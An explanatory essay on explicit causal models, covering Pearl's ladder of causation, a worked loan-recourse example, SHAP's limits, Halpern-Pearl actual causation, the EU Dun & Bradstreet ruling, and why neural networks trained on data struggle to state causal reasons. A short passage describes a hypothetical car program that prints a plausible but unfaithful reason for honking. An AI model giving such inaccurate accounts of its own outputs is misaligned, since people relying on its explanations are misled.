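# Explicit causal models as a way for machines to state rules and reasons, and why neural networks struggle to do so

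## Causal models, rules, reasons and neural networks

An explicit causal model describes a system by naming its quantities, marking which ones directly affect which, and giving the rule that sets each one. Economists, epidemiologists and engineers write such models by hand, usually as arrow diagrams or short lists of equations. AI researchers became interested in them partly because of a complaint that neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, can give the right answer without containing any rule that a person could read as the reason for it.

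Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, gives the example of a self-driving car that honks at a drunken pedestrian and is asked why. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) argued that the car would need a causal model to answer, and they sketched one in which liquor impairs judgment and impaired judgment makes people move erratically. With this model, a program can predict that a drunk pedestrian will react to a horn differently from a sober one, and it can work out what would have happened without the honk. They argued that more driving data would not substitute for such a model.

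In the example, though, liquor, judgment and erratic motion make up a model of the pedestrian. This model explains the honk only if the car's software used it in deciding to honk.

### A loan as a causal model

A case with numbers in it makes the terms easier to pin down. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that decides on loans by computer. In thousands of dollars, the two equations are:

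- savings = 0.3 × income + a personal term
- the bank approves if income + 5 × savings is at least 225

In this example, people looking for a home save 30% of their salary. The personal term covers everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent, an inheritance or a sick parent. An applicant with an income of 75 and savings of 25 scores 75 + 125 = 200, and the bank refuses.

Together these equations form a structural causal model, a set of named variables that each get their value from a stated equation in their direct causes and an unobserved background term. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines the model as four things: the background variables U, the variables V that the model accounts for, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form v ← f(pa,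 u), where pa ("parents") means the direct causes. Income has no cause inside the loan model, so its equation is just a background term. The bank's decision has two parents and no background term, because the computer applies its formula without exception.

The arrow in v ← f(pa, u) shows the direction of causation. Anyone can rearrange the savings equation into a formula for income, and the result is valid algebra but wrong as a causal claim, because a lottery win that doubles somebody's savings does not raise their salary. Pearl made the same point about storms and barometers in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Algebra cannot express that the storm makes the barometer fall and not the reverse.

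An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). To work out do(savings = 30), we replace the savings equation with savings = 30 and leave the other equations unchanged. Income stays the same, and the bank's formula uses the new savings figure.

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In the loan example, it might state what the bank would have decided about the same applicant, with the same personal term, if their income had been higher.

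### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions onto a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. For the loan they look like this:

- **Seeing.** Of the applicants who have 30 in savings, what share does the bank approve? In symbols, P(approved | savings = 30).
- **Doing.** If a grant brought every applicant's savings to 30, what share would the bank approve? In symbols, P(approved | do(savings = 30)).
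- **Imagining.** The bank refused an applicant with an income of 75. Would it have approved had that applicant earned 85?

The questions about seeing and doing sound alike but have different answers. People who have saved 30 tend to earn well, and the bank also considers income. The grant raises people's savings without changing their incomes.

The answers can point in opposite directions, as in an invented hospital that Bareinboim and colleagues describe. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. Three-quarters of the patients lack a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug lowers their chances of survival. It looks good in the records because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people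 have in this example. The imagining question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, and the answer is about 2%.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about doing usually concern the future, while questions about imagining concern the past. Pearl (2018) puts the word "why" on the top rung in a table in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Asking whether aspirin stopped a headache means asking whether the headache would have gone without it. No experiment can settle that for one person on one occasion, because nobody can go back and withhold the pill. Answering the question requires a model of how aspirin and headaches work.

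### Explicit rules and two kinds of reason

The bank's formula is an explicit rule, a general instruction written with variables. A person can read it, check it and apply it to any case in its range. Unlike a list of past decisions, however long, it covers new applicants. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie estimate that roughly 30 million questions could be asked about a model with only ten yes-or-no variables. With more variables, there would soon be more answers than a machine could store, so they reject the idea that a machine could pass for a causal reasoner by looking up its answers.

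A diagram of arrows contains less information than a set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which flame = gas level × igniter. An arrow from gas level to flame shows only that the flame depends on the gas level. The equation also specifies that the flame matches the gas level if someone presses the igniter and stays at zero if nobody does. The equation holds only where there is enough oxygen, which the model does not include.

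Rules of this sort yield reasons, and the loan example contains two kinds. A reason about the world states what caused an event outside the machine, as when the savings equation explains why the applicant has only 25 saved. A reason for an output states what caused the machine to give its answer, as when the bank's computer refused because 200 falls short of the 225 its formula requires. With cars, a reason about the world would answer "what caused this accident?", which Pearl offers in Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* as the sort of question people really care about. A reason for an output would answer "Why did you honk?"

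Mistaking an explanation of a program's output for advice about what to do can cost people money. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who want a bigger rice harvest and consult a program that predicts yield from temperature, sunlight, water and other factors. An explanation of the program's output might suggest that a higher field would have a higher predicted yield if everything else stayed the same. But a field 100 metres higher is also about 1°C colder, so farmers who move uphill on this advice may find that the predicted yield does not change. The explanation can be right about the program and still be bad advice, because it leaves out how altitude affects temperature.

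Both kinds of reason involve a claim about what would have been different. Philosophers have tried to define causation by such claims, saying that c caused e if e would not have occurred without c. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on any simple version of this definition. For example, if two marksmen fatally shoot a prisoner at the same moment, the prisoner would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by the simple definition neither shot was a cause.

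An explanation of a machine's output is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right to the listener. Suppose the car's software honks whenever the camera picks up a bottle, and a separate program then prints that the pedestrian seemed drunk and that drunk people move unpredictably. This explanation may be true of the pedestrian, but it is unfaithful because the software would also have honked at a sober pedestrian carrying a bottle of water. An engineer could find this out by changing one thing at a time, for example by removing the bottle but keeping the drunk pedestrian, and checking whether the car still honks.

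### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula built from many small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

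A neural network's weights start as random numbers and are then set by a training program rather than by a person. The program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error and repeats the process with the next batch, often for billions of examples in all. Standard training reduces the error but does nothing to favour weights that a person could interpret.

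This hardly matters for a small enough network. A single unit trained on the bank's past decisions may end up with a weight of 1 for income, a weight of 5 for savings and a threshold of 225, or the same three numbers scaled up or down. Anyone can read the bank's rule from these numbers. A network with billions of weights that is given the applicant's whole letter instead of two figures may predict the bank's decisions just as well, but it will mostly store what it has learned in distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units holds the information and no single unit stands for one named thing. Income might be a slight shift across several hundred units that also carry age, occupation and the tone of the letter. No single number inside the network is the applicant's income, so there is no obvious place to carry out do(income = 85).

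A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions instead of merely continuing the text. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Because people often give reasons in the training text, a language model will produce fluent reasons on request, and it does so by the same token-by-token prediction that produces the rest of its output.

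A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next, so they can shape the answer. This isn't guaranteed, because the question is also in the input and the model may answer directly from it.

### Pearl's claim of 2018–19

Pearl argued at the time that the prevailing type of learning system could not answer "why" at all. In the January 2018 paper, he wrote that such systems operate almost entirely in a "model-free" mode, optimizing some property of the observed data without reference to the world behind the data. He argued that they therefore cannot reason about interventions or about what would have happened otherwise. His argument relies on the ladder, where answering a question on any rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. Passively collected data are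 on the bottom rung, however much is collected. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a general version of this. UCLA Samueli's *CS professor looks at how AI can use causal reasoning* (2019) reported that Pearl made the case again in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2019.

Pearl and Mackenzie use a made-up pricing program called Charlie to show the sort of mistake Pearl had in mind. Charlie analyzes a drugstore's records, finds that toothpaste sales had not changed when the price did, and recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies have dropped. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had no reason to go elsewhere. More records from the same manager would have led to the same recommendation.

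Some defenders of deep learning objected that it is more than curve fitting, because its practitioners work to keep networks from fitting their training data too closely. Pearl answered that it makes no difference what is optimized, as long as it is a property of the data. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting", but that he was very impressed by how many problems curve fitting could solve. He did not object to using networks for prediction and diagnosis.

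Pearl and Mackenzie wanted machines that could both say what causes what in the world and explain their own actions. A language model might do one without the other. Plenty of text explains why drunk people stumble, and a model trained on it can repeat the explanation whether or not its own decisions are based on anything similar.

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie argued that deep-learning systems cannot answer questions about interventions if they use only bottom-rung data and have no causal model. In their newspaper essay, they allowed that machines could already reach higher rungs in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. Text is not clearly bottom-rung data, since it is full of other people's experiments and causal explanations. After trying ChatGPT, Pearl conceded to Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold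 when the data are text, though he still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own.

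## How an explicit causal model produces a reason

The refused loan applicant earns 75 and has 25 in savings, in thousands of dollars. With the equations for savings and the loan decision, working out whether the bank would have approved them on an income of 85 takes three steps:

1. **Infer the background term.** For an income of 75, the savings equation gives 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 before the personal term. The applicant has 25, so their personal term is 2.5.
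2. **Intervene.** Replace the income equation with income = 85. Leave the other equations alone, and keep the personal term at 2.5.
3. **Recompute.** Savings become 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28. The score becomes 85 + 5 × 28 = 225, which is just enough, and the bank approves.

Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction makes the answer specific to this applicant rather than to people who earn 85 in general. Someone who earns 85 and has a personal term of zero would have savings of 25.5 and a score of 212.5, and the bank would refuse them.

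The inference works here because only one value of the personal term fits the applicant's figures. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations can be run backwards in this way and that no hidden factor affects several variables at once. If several background values fit the facts, the model gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

### What the applicant could do

Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they can do to reverse an automated decision. Most methods look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, and they assume that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. For the loan, these methods give the two middle rows of this table.

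| | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application as it stood | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Change income alone | 100 | 25 | 225 |
| Change savings alone | 75 | 30 | 225 |
| Change income and let savings follow | 85 | 28 | 225 |

An applicant who took the advice to earn 100 would overshoot. Their savings would rise to 32.5 and their score to 262.5. They would have raised their income by 33% when about 13% was enough.

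Karimi and colleagues proved that, except in rare special cases, advice of this kind leads to the predicted result only if the variables people act on don't affect other variables in the model. The advice to save 30 is sound because savings affect only the bank's decision, but the advice about income isn't, because income also affects savings.

To decide which route is easier, they divided each change by the range of that variable in the data. By this measure, earning 10 more takes about half as much effort as saving 5 more. An applicant who receives money from a relative may still find it easier to increase their savings. Such a gift would also differ from the intervention do(savings = 30), because it would add to whatever the applicant saves from their salary instead of replacing the savings equation. Karimi and colleagues allow for both kinds of action and let whoever sets up the problem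 specify which one applies.

They also tried the method on a set of German credit records. The program had classed a 32-year-old man who asked for $1,938 as a risk. The usual method's advice was to wait until he was 38. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their measure would take 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, the usual advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of predictor and 65% more with another. But the researchers calculated these figures from a model whose equations they had fitted to the records by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

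The equations may be wrong. Suppose people really save 20% of their income, not 30%. The applicant's personal term is then 25 − 15 = 10, so an income of 85 would give them savings of 27 and a score of 220. The bank would refuse them again, even though they had followed the model's recommendation. Both versions of the savings equation fit the applicant's present figures exactly.

More data may not help either. Pearl gives a diagram in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. Any data on the three variables would fit this diagram, so an estimate based on it depends entirely on the assumption that the arrows are right. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only the arrows and finds actions that will work with high probability.

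Karimi and colleagues accept that the true model is rarely known, but reply that the usual methods also make a causal assumption, an unstated one, that the inputs don't affect each other. That seems right to the extent that people use the output as advice. An applicant can at least dispute an explicit assumption, such as a savings rate of 30%.

### What attribution scores leave out

Many companies explain automated decisions with attribution scores, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, divides the difference between a decision's output and the average output among the inputs. When the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the standard version of SHAP calculates each input's share by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average.

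In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, the average income is 100 and the average savings are 30, so the average score is 250. The applicant scores 50 points below that. Income's share of the difference is 1 × (75 − 100) = −25, and the share for savings is 5 × (25 − 30) = −25.

This is an accurate reason for the output, since the formula did take 25 points off for each. In the savings equation, an income 25 below average lowers a person's savings by 7.5. This applicant's savings are only 5 below average, so they save more than is typical for their pay. A loan officer who read the two scores, however, might well conclude that the applicant was bad with money and suggest a budgeting course.

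If we follow the effect of income through savings, the low income removes 25 points directly and another 37.5 through savings, or 62.5 in all. The applicant's personal term adds back 12.5. The total is still −50, but income is now the only factor that lowers it. SHAP's standard scores can't show this because the calculation never uses the arrow from income to savings. Some variants of SHAP also take a causal diagram as input, but their results also depend on whether the diagram is right.

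The scores also leave out the threshold. An applicant who learns that income and savings each lost them 25 points still doesn't know that 225 would have been enough, or what changes would have brought them to 225.

### Two stone-throwers and one bottle

It is easy to call the applicant's income or savings a cause of the bank's decision, because changing either would have reversed it. When two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, it is harder to call either shot a cause, because changing what one marksman did would not have saved the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses structural causal models to define an "actual cause", the cause of a particular event.

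One test case comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but under the simple test of whether the bottle would have survived without a given person's throw, neither of them broke it.

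The model has five yes-or-no variables. Two are the throws, and the other three have these equations:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit
- the bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits, or Billy's rock hits

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the shattering only if it meets three conditions, AC1 to AC3. AC2 has two parts, and both must hold.

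- **AC1.** Suzy threw, and the bottle shattered.
- **AC2(a).** We can fix some of the other variables, at their real values or at different ones, so that the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown. Fixing "Billy throws" at no does this.
- **AC2(b).** With Suzy's throw back in place, the bottle must shatter under the same arrangement. It must still shatter if we drop part of the arrangement, or if we put any of the remaining variables back to the values they really had. Suzy's rock hits the bottle in all of these cases, so it shatters.
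- **AC3.** The cause contains nothing superfluous. "Suzy threw and sneezed" fails, because "Suzy threw" is enough.

Billy's throw passes AC1. It also passes AC2(a), because if we fix "Suzy throws" at no, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But it fails AC2(b). When we set Billy's throw back to yes, keep Suzy's at no, and restore "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of no, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole. Billy's throw could have shattered the bottle only if his rock had hit it, and it didn't.

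*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the earlier definition by allowing the other variables to be frozen only at their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. If we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at no and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, the bottle shatters whichever variables we freeze, so his throw is not a cause.

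Under the earlier definition, each marksman's shot is a cause of the death, because we may imagine that the other man held his fire. Under the later definition, the two shots together are the cause, and each shot is part of it. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the later definition. He also says that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best hope is to show that one is useful.

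Leaving out the two variables for the hits changes the result. The bottle now shatters if Suzy or Billy throws, nothing in the model distinguishes them, and by the earlier definition both throws are causes. So whoever picks the variables can decide who is to blame. Halpern and Pearl knew this and called it "a feature of our model, not a bug". They thought it rightly shifted the argument to whether one model represents the events better than another. Lawyers argue in much the same way when they show a jury which side of the body a bullet entered.

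In another example, Billy is in hospital, his doctor forgets to give him his medicine, and he is still ill the next day. The hospital's 99 other doctors didn't give him the medicine either. If the model has variables only for Billy's own doctor, only that doctor's omission is a cause. But if it has a variable for every doctor, all 100 omissions are causes.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) concluded in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that judgments of actual causation are subjective. Halpern (2008) had already argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the equations alone are not enough, and added a theory of what normally happens. A modeller could use it to say that a patient's own doctor normally gives the medicine and strangers down the corridor don't. The modeller must then also choose what to count as normal, but these choices are written down, so a critic can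 point to a missing variable and ask for it to be added.

Model size is another problem. The three-step calculation for the loan stays fast as a model grows because it solves each equation once, but finding an actual cause requires searching for a suitable arrangement of the other variables. In the earlier definition, each yes-or-no variable can be left alone, fixed at yes or fixed at no, so 30 variables have about 200 trillion arrangements. In Halpern's later version, each can only be left alone or frozen at its real value, which reduces the number to about a billion. Programs can skip many of these, but the number still doubles with every variable added.

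### What the listener already knows

By any of these definitions, the applicant's income and savings both caused the refusal. Which one the bank should mention depends on what the person asking already knows, Halpern and Pearl argue in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a man with lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where the man worked, needs to hear that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about the job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres are connected with the disease.

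Their definition represents the listener's knowledge as a set of possible situations, namely all those that the listener can't rule out. A fact explains an event to this listener under four conditions:

- **EX1.** The event happened in every situation that the listener considers possible. They accept that it happened and want to know why.
- **EX2.** In each of those situations where the proposed fact is true, it is enough to cause the event, in the sense of AC1 and AC2.
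- **EX3.** No part of the proposed fact would do the job by itself.
- **EX4.** The listener is unsure about the fact. It is true in some of the situations and false in others.

EX4 excludes most of what a bank might want to tell the applicant. The applicant already knows that they earn 75 and have saved 25, so repeating these figures explains nothing. They don't know the formula, which an explanation can include under a more general version of the definition that allows parts of the causal model. A colleague at the bank who knows the formula but hasn't seen the file would need a figure from the file, such as the income.

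EX2 is strict enough to reject some explanations that sound good. In Halpern and Pearl's example, someone sees that a woman called Victoria has a tan. Her trip to the Canary Islands is not a full explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. The full explanation is that she went and it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl therefore define partial explanations and grade them by probability. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given the trip and the tan, then the trip alone is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

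Some events have no explanation under this definition, because their causes are among the background terms, which the definition doesn't accept as explanations. A modeller can get around this by turning a background term into a named variable. Halpern and Pearl say that people do this all the time, and they mention gods and the names that doctors give to clusters of symptoms. A bank could do the same by adding a variable called "risk profile" to its model. "Your application failed because of your risk profile" would then satisfy the definition.

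A bigger gap, for explanations of machines, is that the four conditions don't require an explanation to be true. They refer only to what the listener considers possible. A bank could give an applicant a false explanation that fits everything the applicant knows. Halpern and Pearl note that a requirement of truth is easy to add. A faithful explanation of an output needs this requirement, because a listener who can't see inside the machine will consider many explanations possible.

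### From arrows to sentences

Neither definition produces an explanation in English, but *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure that does. The results are called Structural Causal Explanations. In the paper's example, the question is why an elderly patient called Hans has bad mobility. In the model, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility.

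The procedure first confirms that Hans's mobility, at 26.2, is below the average of 35.6. It then follows the arrows backwards, checking at each one whether Hans is above or below average on the cause and on the effect, and whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. Better health improves mobility, and Hans is below average on both, so the sentence gets a "because". Age harms health, and Hans is old and unhealthy, so his age gets another "because". Good food habits improve health, but Hans eats well and is still unhealthy, so his diet gets an "although". Where several arrows lead to the same variable, the strongest one gets a "mostly". The finished explanation is that Hans's mobility is poor because his health is poor, and his health is poor mostly because of his age, although he eats well.

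The researchers compared this with CXPlain, an attribution method that trains a second model to estimate how much worse the predictions become when an input is missing. CXPlain gave the highest score to age, then food habits, then health. Health is the only direct cause of mobility in the model, and it came last. The scores also had no plus or minus sign, so a reader could not tell that age was bad for Hans and his diet was good for him. (SHAP's scores do have signs.)

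For the loan, the same procedure would report that the score is low mostly because of low savings, and also because of low income, and that savings are low because income is low. This is better than two scores of −25 because it includes the arrow from income to savings. But the "mostly" is questionable, because savings are ranked first on the basis of their weight in the formula, which is 5, while the weight of income is 1. If the bank recorded savings in dollars and income in thousands of dollars, the weight of savings would be 0.005 and income would be ranked first. The explanation also compares the applicant with the average instead of working out what would have happened with a different income, so it doesn't show that an income of 85 would have been enough.

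Zečević and colleagues point out that their procedure works on the output of any program that infers a causal diagram from data. It will therefore turn a wrong diagram into a sentence as fluent as one from a correct diagram. When they ran one such program on the data for the Hans example, the resulting explanation was that his health was bad mostly because of his good food habits. The program had assumed straight-line relationships, but the real ones were curved. A reader can see that something is wrong with that explanation, which is an advantage over a table of weights, though an error that sounded sensible would be harder to catch.

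They also asked 22 people to judge what causes what in four everyday examples. The answers were far from random, but they varied more as the number of variables grew. Some people had loops in mind, in which treatment speeds up recovery, which then reduces the need for treatment. The procedure can't handle loops, because it works back along the arrows until it reaches a variable with no causes.

### What EU law requires

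In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what counts as an explanation of a credit decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret.

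An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. When the woman tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the data about her that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law requires.

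On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the company can't comply by handing over a network's weights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual about the machine's output. The loan applicant might be told that an income of 100 would have been enough with the same savings, or savings of 30 with the same income. The right is meant to let people understand and contest a decision, and the single-input answers are the useful ones for this because they show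 how the formula treats the figures on the form. The answer of 85 is useful to someone planning what to do next.

On trade secrets, the Court required companies to show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

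The words "actually applied" mattered in this case because the Vienna court saw clear indications that what Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman was false. The score she received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. She could not have learned from that information why she was refused, however clearly the company had written it.

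The same thing can happen even when the company is careful. In the loan example, the formula itself makes the decisions, so an explanation based on it is bound to be faithful. Suppose instead that the bank uses a neural network, and that an analyst later fits "income + 5 × savings is at least 225" to its past decisions. The formula might match nearly all of them even if the network relies heavily on postcodes, provided that people with low incomes and savings mostly live in the same few districts. All the calculations in this section would give the same results, but they would describe the analyst's formula rather than the network.

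The analyst can check by sending the network pairs of made-up applications that differ only in savings or only in postcode, or go further and intervene on the network's internals. Without such a check, an applicant from one of those districts might be told that savings of 30 would have been enough, save another $5,000, and be refused again.

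## Why data alone do not tell a network what causes what

An analyst who suspects that the bank's network relies on postcodes can change a postcode and see whether the output changes. A network in training usually can't run such experiments on the world. It gets a fixed set of records, and several causal models may fit those records equally well.

### Two pairs of coin models

Suppose a machine displays two digits, X and Y. In thousands of recordings the digits always match, and they show 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Two models would produce these records:

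- **Copying.** A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X.
- **Hidden coin.** A fair coin that nobody sees sets both X and Y.

No statistical test on the records can separate these models, because they generate the same data. But suppose someone opens the machine and sets X to 1. If Y copies X, then Y will be 1. If a hidden coin sets both digits, the intervention cuts X off from the coin but does not affect Y, so Y is 1 only half the time. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1 in both models, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in the copying model and 1/2 in the hidden-coin model.

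An experiment would settle that question, but some pairs of models predict the same results even for experiments. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U hidden. One model sets Y = U, and the other sets Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

| X | U | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
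| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both equations, each combination of X and Y comes up a quarter of the time. Setting X to either value leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and setting Y does not affect X. But for a toss on which X = 1 and Y = 1, the equations imply different values for what Y would have been had X been 0. If Y = U, then U was 1, and Y would still have been 1. If Y = X xor U, then U was 0, and Y would have been 0.

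Bareinboim and colleagues describe nearly the same pair of models with a drug in place of the coin X. In the first model the drug does nothing, while in the second it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A randomized trial would find in both models that half the patients die whether or not they take the drug. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first model and would have lived without the drug in the second.

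### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any structural causal model, and for any rung of Pearl's ladder above the lowest, there is another model that agrees with it on the rungs below but differs on that rung. This generalizes Pearl's point that answering a question on any rung requires information, whether data or assumptions, from that rung or a higher one.

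"Almost all" here means that if we drew a causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the chance of drawing one that collapses would be zero. Mathematicians say that such a set of exceptions has "measure zero". Similarly, a dart thrown at a ruler has zero chance of landing at exactly 7 centimetres, although that point exists.

Observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions, because every causal model has a rival that produces the same observations but differs on the effect of at least one intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on each other, the rival can be a model in which one unseen variable sets all of them.

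In some models, experiments do show what would have happened under a different action. The copying model is one. An experimenter who sets X finds that Y matches it every time, so on any toss Y would have been 0 had X been 0. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives another example, a model with no randomness. People deliberately build machines like this, including the bank's formula. It always gives the same decision for the same figures, so anyone who can run it on changed figures can find out what it would have decided. In this respect, a reason for an output can be easier to get than a reason about the world, because a program can be rerun on a changed input while a patient can't relive the same week.

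Shpitser and Pearl (2012) showed in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* exactly which counterfactual probabilities can be determined from experiments. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) examines which counterfactuals an experimenter could sample directly with a given set of physical operations.

### Larger networks and more data

A network that has learned the copying model makes the same errors on the matching digits as one that has learned the hidden-coin model, so training to reduce error does not favor either. Which model a network learns would depend on things like its design and random starting weights.

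A larger network does not solve this problem, even though large networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines neural causal models, in which a small neural network replaces each equation, and proves that every structural causal model has a neural one that matches it on all three rungs. Networks can therefore represent the right answer. But the paper also proves that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so many neural causal models fit the same observations perfectly and predict different effects of interventions. A larger network can represent the copying model, the hidden-coin model and many others, so increasing its size only adds more candidates.

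More records of the same kind don't help either. With a million matching pairs instead of a hundred, we can be nearly sure that the digits never differ, but both models predict that.

The theorem is about what can be inferred from data on a given rung, and assumes nothing about how the network works. It doesn't rule out learning about causes from text. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that it also doesn't prove causal inference impossible in general. Much of their field studies which extra information is enough to make such inference possible.

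### What does help

An experiment that sets X once or twice is enough to expose the hidden coin. A program that acts in the world can run such experiments itself, but a log of past actions doesn't always count as one. Kori and Russo explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) that such a log reveals the effects of actions if someone chose the actions at random, or if no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome. The drugstore records that misled Charlie, the pricing program, met neither condition, because competitors' prices influenced both the manager's prices and the sales.

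*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) offers some evidence from networks trained to predict environments with several agents. Stronger interventions in the training data improved the networks' predictions, including in environments that differed from the training ones. Supplying the correct causal graph did not improve predictions further when the networks had equivalent data and could observe everything, but it did limit errors when they could observe only part of the environment.

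**Assumptions about the graph.** In the invented hospital from earlier, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, though only 25% would survive if everyone took it. Suppose we know that, apart from chance, doctors decide who gets the drug on blood pressure alone. We can then compute the 25% from the same records, without an experiment:

1. Split the patients by blood pressure. About 24% have high blood pressure and 76% don't.
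2. Find the survival rate of drug-takers in each group. It is 100% among those with high blood pressure and about 1.6% among the rest.
3. Average the two rates, weighting each by its group's share of all patients. This gives 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 1.6%, or about 25%.

The calculation uses the arrows but none of the equations. If the doctors had also considered how strong each patient looked, and nobody had recorded this, the same calculation could give a wrong answer and the records would not show it. Xia and colleagues' method trains networks structured to match a known graph, and also determines whether the graph and the data are enough to identify the effect.

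Counterfactuals need stronger assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl mention monotonicity, which for a drug could mean that it never harms anyone, so a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. If a trial then finds the same death rate with and without the drug, the drug can't have saved anyone either, because any lives saved would have lowered the death rate.

Suppose a clinic's records show that flu and coughing go together. In a bad flu winter, both become more common. In a spring with a lot of pollen, coughing becomes more common but flu doesn't. Comparing the two seasons shows that flu causes coughing and not the reverse, which records from a single unchanging season could not show. The changes in flu virus and pollen serve as experiments, provided that we know, or are willing to assume, which quantity each one disturbed.

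### What an agent must learn to cope with change

A program with a correct causal model can cope with such changes by applying each one to the model and recomputing. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes with enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model, however its developers built or trained it.

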